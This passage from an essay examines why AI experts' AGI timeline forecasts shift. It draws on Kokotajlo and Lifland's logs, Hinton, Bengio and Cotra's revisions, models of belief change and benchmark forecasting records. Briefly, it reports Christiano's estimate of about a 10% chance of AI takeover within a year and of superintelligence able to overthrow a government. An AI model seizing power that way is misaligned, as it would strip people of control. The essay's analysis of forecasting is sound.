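| Forecast made | Kokotajlo: Automated Coder | Lifland: Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: AGI | Lifland: AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
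| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | not given here | not given here |

The April dates for AGI are approximate because Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote only that their AGI medians had shifted "about 1.5 years sooner". For August, the table includes only the Automated Coder dates from Lifland and colleagues' main chart. Lifland and colleagues also made explicit that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. A forecast that allows for a deliberate slowdown would be later, so part of the shift since January may come from clarifying this assumption.

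The November 2026 update moved the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027 and was mainly about that third milestone. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Lifland's part of that revision was large. In August he had given the Automated Coder a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, which suggests a little under 20% by the end of 2027. AGI is very unlikely to arrive before the Automated Coder, because AGI must also be able to program. So his chance of AGI before 2028 must also have been below 20%, and less than three months later it was at least 35%. That increase implies a Bayes factor of at least two, and probably much more.

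### The conversions of 2023

The best-known reversals are much less well documented. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told CBS in March 2023 that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. In May, after leaving Google, he told the *New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even further. That week he gave a new forecast of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

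Within about two months, he had shortened his new forecast and was describing his old one as longer than he had at first. The milestones he described differed slightly, which may explain both changes. But he gave both accounts of his old view in interviews after changing his mind, and people sometimes misremember their former opinions.

Hinton gave technical reasons for his reversal. Language models stored far more knowledge than any person while using far fewer connections than a human brain, so he thought their learning method might be better than the brain's. Identical copies of a digital model can also learn different things and share them, which people can't do. He changed his mind about both the timeline and the danger, and said he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks.

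Hinton's timeline seems to have changed little since 2023, when his range ran from 2028 to 2043. In November 2026 he said he had been telling people that AI might become smarter than humans within ten years, which is compatible with that range, according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), a repost and therefore a weak source. He had just heard Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, say it might happen within 18 months, and he called that terrifying. A social media post reproduced in the same article claims that Christiano convinced him, but in the remarks quoted there, Hinton says he will pass Christiano's timeline on to European leaders and doesn't adopt it himself.

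Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or a couple of decades. He changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT came out, because its command of language surprised him. Like Hinton, he also changed his view of the danger, although he had known the arguments about AI risk for years.

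Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, made the most complete reversal of the three. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3 gave nonsensical answers to nonsensical questions, and he described those answers as "cluelessly clueless". About a year later he told a podcast interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had expected machines to take hundreds of years to approach the human mind, and he now thought they might soon surpass it.

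Hofstadter's reasons had built up over decades, as computers mastered chess, then Go, then translation and conversation. He was also astonished that a network passing information in only one direction could produce anything like thought, because he had long argued that minds depend on loops. He gave no new date. He was not sure that AI would destroy humanity, and much of his distress was that people would become insignificant compared with it.

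### Revisions with numbers

Ajeya Cotra gave probabilities before and after her change of mind, which makes the change easier to measure. In 2020 she estimated when companies could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median was about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036. In August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, she published an update that moved the median to about 2040 and the chance by 2036 to about 35%. The increase in the 2036 probability corresponds to a Bayes factor of about three, spread over two years.

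Some of her reasons came from events, such as the continued success of larger models. Others came from rethinking her own assumptions. She had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, and that training it might require less computing power than she had supposed. Her update was about the date, and she did not present it as a change in how dangerous AI would be.

Even the revised forecast may have rested on a poor estimate of algorithmic progress. In a later review of Cotra's model, quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that algorithms had been improving by 200% a year, not the 30% that the model assumed. Over ten years, 30% a year multiplies efficiency by about 14, and 200% a year by about 59,000.

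In 2026 Cotra found that she had again underestimated AI progress. On 14 January she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by 5 March her forecast already felt much too conservative, though she warned that METR's estimate was very noisy, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Her revision concerned one year's progress, not AGI, but it is unusually well documented because she had written down her whole forecast range in advance.

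Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, moved in both directions. Early in 2025 he had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have let AI complete eight-hour tasks by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he reports that the length of tasks AI could complete was instead doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Although progress had sped up by about half, this counted against the shortest timelines because he had thought an even larger increase was possible.

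In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt later put the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at only about 6%. Mowshowitz notes that he expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. After METR's November report on Anthropic, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong. He called the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* This doesn't show that his 6% estimate was a mistake, because it was for an earlier deadline and a specific definition of powerful AI.

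Even a careful forecaster's estimates can change without any news. In the comments on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one forecaster gave a median of early 2031 for the full automation of AI research and placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After examining their numbers more closely, the forecaster moved to slightly longer timelines and admitted that their views weren't very stable on reflection. A change of a few months in a published median may reflect only this kind of instability.

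### When the date changes but the danger does not

Christiano's statements of November 2026 sounded like a conversion to extreme pessimism. In an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. In October 2023 he had told Patel that AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, had a 15% chance of existing by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. Building a Dyson sphere sounds harder, so the two forecasts aren't strictly comparable, but a third within a year is still far more than one would expect from someone who had recently given 15% by 2030.

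His view of what such AI would do seems to have changed much less. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If almost all of that risk comes from the superintelligence he described, he gives it about a 30% chance of taking over in that time (10% divided by a third). In 2023 he put the overall probability of an AI takeover at 22%. These numbers cover different periods and conditions, but they don't suggest he has come to see advanced AI as much more hostile. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

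Christiano's two forecasts were three years apart, so it is also unclear how quickly he changed his mind. He told Patel he had been thinking about these possibilities especially in the last few weeks, which fits a sudden revision, but he may have been moving in that direction since 2024.

Others changed their minds at the same time without giving figures. Tom Davidson, who devised the method that gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036, reported a strong update towards shorter timelines in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He wrote that AI was speeding up research more than he had realised and was also improving faster. He updated only moderately on the separate question of whether automated research, once it begins, would accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

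### Moving together

The chart of repeat forecasters mentioned earlier, from the forecasting company FutureSearch, runs up to April 2026. It includes only people who gave some indication of their uncertainty and whose definitions of AGI were close to "most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their forecasts earlier. In 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026, including the chart's author, moved it earlier.

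Definitions still vary within the chart. To make it readable, the author rounded the forecast dates to four points in time, so a forecast from August 2025 appears under "late 2025". He also had to guess many of the uncertainty ranges. These adjustments should affect the size of the changes more than their direction. However, because the chart covers "everyone who changed their forecast", it leaves out anyone who reconsidered and kept the same forecast.

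These forecasters lengthened their timelines in 2025 and then shortened them, which still suggests they were responding to something recent. If they had been catching up slowly with one old trend, they should have kept moving in the same direction. They may have been responding to news about AI or to each other, since the author took other people's revisions as evidence that he should revise his own forecast.

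### Experts who hardly moved

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, knew neural networks as well as they did, but he publicly disagreed with both in 2023. He continued to doubt that language models would lead to human-level AI.

Other experts expected AGI early and had little to revise. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in 2011 that the most likely year for human-level AI was 2025 and that his mean estimate was 2028. In October 2023 he still gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2028. Although the first 2028 figure is a mean and the second a median, the year stayed the same while the time remaining fell from 17 years to five.

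The METR report of November 2026 also left some people's views largely unchanged. Mowshowitz made only minor changes because he had made his major ones earlier. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were now overreacting. Naam argues for an update in the opposite direction in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He concludes that the tasks AI can complete in real work are much shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

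### Why famous conversions are a biased sample

Reporters have little reason to interview an expert whose opinion hasn't changed since last year. They are more likely to write about someone who has abandoned the position that made them well known. Hinton made headlines for shortening his timelines, and Kokotajlo for lengthening his.

Suppose that out of 1,000 experts, 30 shorten their timelines by ten years in a given year, 20 lengthen theirs by ten years and 950 don't move. The average timeline shortens by just over a month. A newspaper reader who sees interviews with ten of the first 30 could easily conclude that the whole field had changed its mind. (These numbers are invented, but most LEAP panelists also stayed close to their earlier answers.)

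Counting conversions is also misleading when the converts influence one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people behind the November alarm as a small world in which Cotra and Christiano, for example, are married. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already begun to shorten his timelines when he heard Christiano's interview. He wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that the interview added "further fuel", partly because of Christiano's standing in the field.

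Many of them also relied on the same investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers had to trust the judgment of a few investigators. Ten people who updated on the report therefore do not amount to ten independent assessments of the evidence. The economist Karthik Tadepalli is a partial exception. According to 80,000 Hours, he tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced.

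The two long logs are also a selected sample. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast AI for a living, revise their forecasts on a regular schedule and publish their reasons. Lifland reconstructed their early views only after *AI 2027* had made the group famous. A researcher who expected AGI in 2070, paid little attention and still expects it in 2070 would have had no reason to keep a log.

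## Why might an expert change all at once?

If a researcher who expects AGI in 2070, pays little attention to forecasting and keeps no log changes her mind, she may well do it in one step. There are at least six possible explanations for such a step, and in some of them her belief did not change suddenly. Most come from research on other subjects, such as inflation and political attitudes. Nobody seems to have tested any of them directly on AI experts. The evidence about AI consists of a few people's accounts of themselves and forecasts collected for other purposes.

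### Forecasts that nobody reopens

Reconsidering a forecast takes effort, and most AI researchers lose little by having an outdated one. Economists built sticky-information models to describe firms and households in a similar position, which react slowly to news about inflation. In these models, people keep using an old forecast until they next update it, when they take in all the news they have missed. In related models of inattention, people choose what to follow and neglect subjects where a mistake would do them little harm.

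Suppose, for illustration, that each year's evidence justifies bringing the expected date of AGI forward by two years. A researcher who reconsiders her estimate once every four years will hold it steady and then move it by eight years all at once. A colleague who starts with the same estimate but reconsiders it every month will move it two months at a time and reach the same date. The first researcher's jump is larger because it reflects four years of evidence, not because she overreacted.

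If inattention is the cause, the size of a revision should depend on how long ago the person last reconsidered, and the new date should be close to what attentive forecasters already believe. The revision should come when the person has an occasion to think about the subject, such as a survey invitation or a new job. But if people reconsider only when something startles them, many of their overdue revisions would follow the same event, such as the release of ChatGPT, and observers could easily mistake the effect of several years' evidence for the effect of that event.

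Putting things off can become a habit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), recalls that when his AI safety institute was short of money, people who had planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate next year when the time came. He advised students who meant to give later to donate about $5 every three months, changing the amount and the organisation each time, so that they would keep practising how to reconsider. Forecasters who publish on a fixed schedule, as Kokotajlo and Lifland do, get similar practice.

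Carlsmith says his concern about AI varies from day to day, and relays Katja Grace's suggestion that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind when they produce a number. If so, an expert's forecast could also jump because an interviewer brought up one consideration rather than another. Such a jump should often reverse within days, unlike one that comes from catching up on old news.

### When one assumption carries the forecast

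Some forecasts depend almost entirely on a single assumption. A researcher who believes current methods will stop improving well below human ability has no need to follow how fast AI is improving. If she gives up that assumption, she has to replace the whole forecast.

A careful forecaster would give the ceiling a probability and adjust it as evidence came in. Suppose that AGI by 2040 has a 5% chance if there is a ceiling and a 70% chance if there isn't, and that the odds start at 10 to 1 in favour of a ceiling. Every year brings evidence 1.5 times as likely without a ceiling as with one. A forecaster who weighs both possibilities starts at 11%, reaches 33% after five years and 40% after six. Another forecaster adopts whichever assumption looks more likely and ignores the other. She says 5% for five years and 70% in the sixth, although she has seen exactly the same evidence. (All of these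 figures are illustrative.)

Here the probability itself jumps, not only the median date as in the earlier two-scenario example, and it overshoots the 40% that the evidence supports. The person's other forecasts that relied on the ceiling, such as those about jobs or spending on computing power, should change at the same time. Their explanation should also be more about how AI works than about any recent result, as Hinton's was when he compared digital networks with brains.

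Yudkowsky suspects that many experts had no model of future AI progress to replace. He describes a conference panel at which most of the well-known AI researchers present agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and the other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was between 50 and 60%. Within months a paper reported up to 70%, which was still below the threshold, but Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panelists had only just begun to model future progress.

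If he is right, an expert's first serious attempt at a forecast could look to outsiders like a sudden conversion. But the panelists may have hesitated because a wrong two-year prediction would soon embarrass them, while a wrong prediction about the distant future would not. The story is also one man's recollection of one panel.

Yudkowsky thinks that researchers who call AGI decades away are often reporting how hard it would feel to build with their current tools. Such an estimate might barely change until they see how to do it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before the brothers flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky uses these cases to argue that researchers feel much the same about a technology whether it is two years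 away or fifty. He chose them because the experts were wrong, and he acknowledges that people also called flight decades away when it really was.

### Head and gut

Some people followed AI closely, predicted its progress correctly and were still shaken when they saw it, which neither neglect nor a mistaken model explains. Carlsmith, writing in 2023 about the risk of an AI catastrophe rather than about timelines, attributes their reaction to a difference between explicit belief and gut expectation. He had correctly expected language models to improve quickly, but when he first used one of the newest, part of him was surprised that it was real.

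Carlsmith had a similar reaction to a paper about 25 artificial characters living in a simulated town, which made him feel more inclined to think that he was living in a simulation himself. But a year earlier, he would have said that he was very likely to see something like this eventually, so the paper should hardly have changed his view. He calls recognising this reaction "noticing your non-confusion", a phrase he takes from Trevor Levin. Unlike someone who is confused, a person in this position has seen what she expected, but discovers that she never believed it at a gut level.

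His worked example concerns GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She estimates the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her overall figure is

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%.

Then GPT-6 arrives and is as capable as she expected. By her own reckoning, she should move from 18% to 20%. But when she sees the model, her gut reaction moves her to 50%. Her earlier forecast accounts for only two of those 32 points. If she had known how she would feel and trusted that feeling, she would have started at 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.

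Carlsmith uses a bet to show why this is a fault and not just a change of mood. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. Before GPT-6 exists, an expert agrees to sell the ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 in that case, so the price seems good. But when GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, she values the ticket at $50 and still has to sell it for $30.

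He found the same fault in a report he had written in 2021, which put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He had given a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by then, so these figures implied a risk of only about 8% if they did. On reflection, he expected that machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion would frighten him much more than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate. By the 1/x bound, he should have thought beforehand that such a large increase was less than 50% likely.

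People may not have good reason to defer to a future gut feeling. Someone who is afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on the plane, but that gives her no reason to raise her estimate in advance. Carlsmith says that whether to defer is a matter of judgment. He usually trusts his later self, who will have seen more, and says he would have to trust that self equally if it were less afraid. He also notes that people sometimes react too little to an AI achievement once it happens, because it seems ordinary in a world where they still have everyday problems such as back pain.

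The same thing could happen with timelines. A forecaster might say that she would expect AGI by 2035 if AI could do a week of research unaided, then watch it do so and say 2029. Detecting this requires a record of her earlier conditional forecast, and few people have published such forecasts about their own timelines. Without one, it is hard to tell a gut reaction from the ordinary surprise that Bengio described after ChatGPT. The direct evidence is mostly Carlsmith's introspection, though a reader of his essay reported a similar gut reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4.

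### Doubts kept private

A sudden public statement may also express a belief that the speaker has held for years. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one privately wants or thinks because telling the truth would have bad consequences. When speaking openly becomes safer, people who have long agreed with one another may all speak within a short time. Kuran developed the idea to explain political surprises, including revolutions.

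Ten researchers might all privately expect AGI within fifteen years but differ in how many others must say so before they will. If the first will speak regardless, the second once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, then the first researcher's statement leads all ten to speak. But if the second researcher also waits for two others, nobody follows the first, and he looks like an eccentric. An observer would conclude that the two groups held very different opinions, even though they privately agree.

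Simulations can reproduce the gap between private and public opinion. In *Impact of Cognitive Dissonance on Social Hysteresis* (2024), each simulated person has a private opinion and an expressed one. When each person was influenced by one other person at a time, private and expressed opinion were equally balanced across the population. With two at a time, one side dominated expressed opinion more than it did private opinion. This shows that social pressure can produce the gap under the model's rules, not that it has done so among AI researchers.

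Carlsmith thinks the main barriers to changing one's mind quickly are social, such as embarrassment, loyalty to a group and concern for status. If an expert had been hiding her view, her private letters, anonymous survey answers or career decisions should match the new statement better than the old one. Hinton said he left Google to speak freely about the risks, but he also described a recent change in what he expected, so greater freedom to speak can't be the whole explanation. It also doesn't easily explain why the forecast dates in the AI Impacts surveys moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, because respondents did not have to defend their answers in public.

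### The argument about fire alarms

Private doubts are more likely to emerge together if some event makes it safe to voice them. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no such event would come before AGI. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted 10% of the time.

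Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look panicky, so people stay calm while they check how others are reacting, and the others do the same. A fire alarm solves this because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. He says the alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without looking foolish.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect no equivalent for AGI. When AI does something impressive, critics can always reply that the task was easier than people had thought. That was largely true of chess, since the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 used techniques that did not generalise. Yudkowsky took the Go program AlphaGo more seriously because its methods were more general, but did not claim to know how many years away AGI was. After any breakthrough, nobody would know how many more were needed. Leading researchers had also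 said what would convince them, such as seeing for themselves how to build AGI with their current tools, but he thought these conditions would not be met until AGI was nearly finished.

Grace (2021) replied that people don't usually come to act on a danger this way, even a fire. She cites a filmed repeat of the experiment in which people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats despite a ringing alarm as well as smoke. She thinks that when alarms do get people out, it is often because somebody in authority has told them to leave or because the noise is unbearable.

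In Grace's account, concern normally rises in small steps. When there might be a fire, someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another person thinks so too, and a third goes to look. Anyone who leaves stakes some reputation on there being a fire, which makes it a little easier for the next person to follow. Eventually there may be two camps, each approving of those who join it, so a newcomer doesn't need much courage to join the worried one. Grace says that worries about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering both spread from small groups. She suggests that someone like Stephen Hawking announcing concern is more like an alarm than AlphaGo was, because a respected person has taken responsibility for the judgment.

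On Yudkowsky's account, many people should stay silent or undecided until very late, while on Grace's, opinion should shift gradually as speaking becomes easier. The AI Impacts surveys seem to fit Grace's account better, since the HLMI date moved earlier in each of the 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveys. METR's November 2026 report acted partly as an alarm for a small group of forecasters. But Mowshowitz had already made his main revisions, and Naam drew the opposite conclusion from other data, which fits Yudkowsky's claim that any sign short of AGI will remain open to argument.

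Grace also questions whether the smoke experiment shows hidden fear. Participants who stayed said they had decided the smoke was steam, air-conditioning vapour or a truth gas. A group may be right to be calmer than a lone person because it has more observers. She also finds it just as hard to wear a cape in public, which wouldn't make her look frightened. If the participants were being honest, being with other people changed what they believed as well as what they were willing to say.

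### The company an expert keeps

Other people can change an AI forecaster's beliefs too. Lifland looked back over his log and guessed that he had shortened his timelines partly because he spent time with people whose timelines were shorter.

Influence of this kind usually works slowly, but it can produce a jump when someone changes colleagues. Suppose a researcher's own estimate is 2050, and she gives it 70% of the weight and her colleagues' typical date 30%. In a university department where people say 2060, she will say 2053. If she joins a company where people say 2032, she will say 2045 without having learned anything else about AI. That may be reasonable, since her new colleagues could know things that she doesn't. If their influence explains the change, her forecast should settle between her old date and theirs, and move back if she leaves.

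However, a job change is poor evidence that new colleagues influenced an expert, because people also choose whom they spend time with. *Network polarization*, a study of friendships and political attitudes in two groups of Swiss university students, found robust evidence that students chose friends who agreed with them and weaker evidence that friends changed each other's attitudes. An expert who already expected AGI soon would be more likely to take a job among people who agreed. Kokotajlo's log shows that his timeline shortened around the time he joined OpenAI, but it doesn't show which happened first.

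The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 came closest to testing whether AI forecasters can be persuaded. When it ended, the experts' and superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI were still 14 years apart. Hearing the other side's case was evidently not enough to make most of them agree, though arguing with opponents for a few months is different from working among friends for years.

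### Opinions with two stable states

The sixth explanation is that some attitudes can rest in either of two positions but not between them. Its mathematical form is the cusp model, part of the catastrophe theory that the mathematician René Thom proposed around 1970. In the version that *Cusp Catastrophe Regression and Its Application in Public Health and Behavioral Research* sets out, an attitude *Y* changes at the rate

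α + β*Y* − *Y*³,

and comes to rest where this is zero. In research on attitudes, α usually stands for the information a person has, and β for how much the subject matters to them. If β is zero or negative, there is one resting point for each value of α, and the attitude follows the information smoothly. If β is positive, there are two stable resting points whenever α² is less than 4β³/27.

The table applies this to an imaginary expert. A negative attitude means the expert thinks AGI is far off, and a positive one means they think it is near. The units are arbitrary.

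| Information (α) | Low involvement (β = −3) | High involvement (β = 3), information rising | High involvement (β = 3), information falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.8 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| −1 | −0.3 | −1.9 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −1.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

As favourable information builds up, the highly involved expert hardly changes her view until α reaches 2, and then she switches sides. She switches back only when α falls to −2. This dependence on where she started is called hysteresis. If α is 0, two equally involved experts with identical information can hold opposite views, depending on which side each was on before.

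Van der Maas, Dalege and Waldorp (2020), in *The polarization within and across individuals*, derive this behaviour by treating an attitude as a network of connected elements. They apply the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets. Close attention to a subject corresponds to low temperature, at which the parts of a magnet align. *Consensus Formation Among Mobile Agents in Networks of Heterogeneous Interaction Venues* (2023) explains that hysteresis appears only above a critical level of attention.

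Some evidence for the model comes from politics. In *Sudden Transitions in Attitudes*, van der Maas, Kolstein and van der Pligt (2003) fitted the model to large data sets on political attitudes and looked for signs of a cusp, such as two clusters of opinion with few people between them, sudden jumps, and delays before the jumps. They concluded that the data supported the model, with information and involvement as its two controls. But they also found that involvement might be correlated with political attitude, which would make the two hard to separate, and called for better measurement of both controls.

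The main objection is still that the variables are hard to measure. *Quantitative Agent Based Model of Opinion Dynamics* calls applying catastrophe theory to real life "extremely cumbersome", because researchers must put precise numbers on delicate psychological quantities. Researchers also have not agreed on what β represents. According to *Discrete Model of Opinion Changes Using Knowledge and Emotions as Control Variables*, it has stood for involvement, preconceptions and the importance of the issue. *Involvement as a Polarizing Factor* (2025) noted that nobody had systematically studied the assumed link between involvement and extreme attitudes. The team behind the 2020 network model describes it as "just a first attempt" in a note for the UvA Institute for Advanced Study.

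The inattention models predict that the largest jumps in AI timelines will come from people who seldom think about AGI, whereas the cusp model predicts that they will come from the people who care about it most, and that those people will then be slow to change back. Kokotajlo and Lifland are as involved as anyone, yet in 2025 both moved their dates later and in 2026 both moved them earlier again, with many intermediate estimates along the way. The cusp model may fit an expert who has spent years publicly defending one side better than it fits people who revise a number every few months.

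## Did the reversals follow new information, or trends that were already visible?

Whether a revision followed news or a trend that was already visible depends on what evidence was public beforehand and how strongly it favoured the new date. When Hinton, Bengio and others changed their minds in 2023, much of the relevant evidence was two or three years old, though it was less conclusive than it looks now. The revisions of 2025 and 2026 came more from recent measurements, and partly from changes in the forecasters' own assumptions.

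### The scaling laws of 2020

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next word of a text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they added computing power, data or model size. Across several orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in computing power lowered it by roughly a tenth. A few months later OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large as its predecessor and could attempt new tasks after seeing a few examples.

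People who think the reversals of 2023 came late can point to these results. By the end of 2020, anyone following the field could see that larger models would predict text better. The Metaculus median for AGI fell by about 30 years between 2020 and October 2022, and Cotra shortened her timeline in August 2022, so the public evidence was enough to persuade some well-informed people before ChatGPT came out.

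But nobody could tell from Kaplan's curve how far the loss must fall before a model could prove theorems or run a research project. One forecaster might have thought that language models would level off well short of human reasoning, and another that they would match it. Both could expect the curve to continue for years, so its continuation was barely evidence for one view over the other (a Bayes factor near 1). It was strong evidence only against the view that larger models would stop improving altogether.

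Evidence about what the larger models could do was more useful for settling that disagreement, and most of it arrived after 2020. Hofstadter had looked at some of it when he dismissed GPT-3 in 2022, though he may have misjudged it.

### Forecasts that fell short

The case for delayed recognition is stronger where forecasters predicted test scores that could be checked later. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest to forecast scores on several benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. The best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was then about 7%. The forecasters expected it to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they expected 57% and the best model scored 67.5%. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberately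 misleading inputs. Their largest errors were about language models, the kind of system that the scaling laws described.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an earlier study by the institute found experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY, a reading comprehension test.

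The institute's LEAP panel made a similar error in late 2025. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The problem set changes over time and later scores may be lower, but the institute says it will resolve the question at 33% or higher.

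A reader pointed out that this set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the forecast of 14% amounted to about two. If the problems were equally hard and independent, a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in 20. The question also counts the best score among many models, which makes a lucky high score more likely. According to the same reader, when the panel made its forecasts, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. The panel probably underestimated progress, but by less than the percentages suggest.

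The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon indicate more clearly how its members were thinking. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In April 2026 the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

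Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of December implies a doubling time of about 216 days, and the superforecasters' figure implies about 209. Both are much closer to the long-run figure of 210 days that Greenblatt had cited than to the 135 days he had found for 2025. If horizons at 80% success grow as fast as those at 50%, a forecaster who started from 1.5 hours and used the faster rate would have predicted about 5.6 hours by the end of 2026. The panelists may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but their medians look like extrapolations from the old trend, without regard to the recent one.

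### A group that mostly got it right

Forecasters do not always underestimate benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with results at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was far more optimistic about AI progress than most experts.

| Measure | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
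|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
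| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. An attentive group could therefore predict a year of benchmark progress fairly well. This supports the view that others who had the same data and expected much less were slow to recognize the trend.

Yet respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Epoch AI illustrates how this can happen with Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. They disagree mainly about how much one can infer about AGI from benchmark scores, rather than how fast the scores will rise. An expert can therefore predict every score correctly and still expect AGI to be far off, and a missed benchmark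 forecast doesn't by itself show that someone's timeline was too long.

### What the time-horizon trend can support

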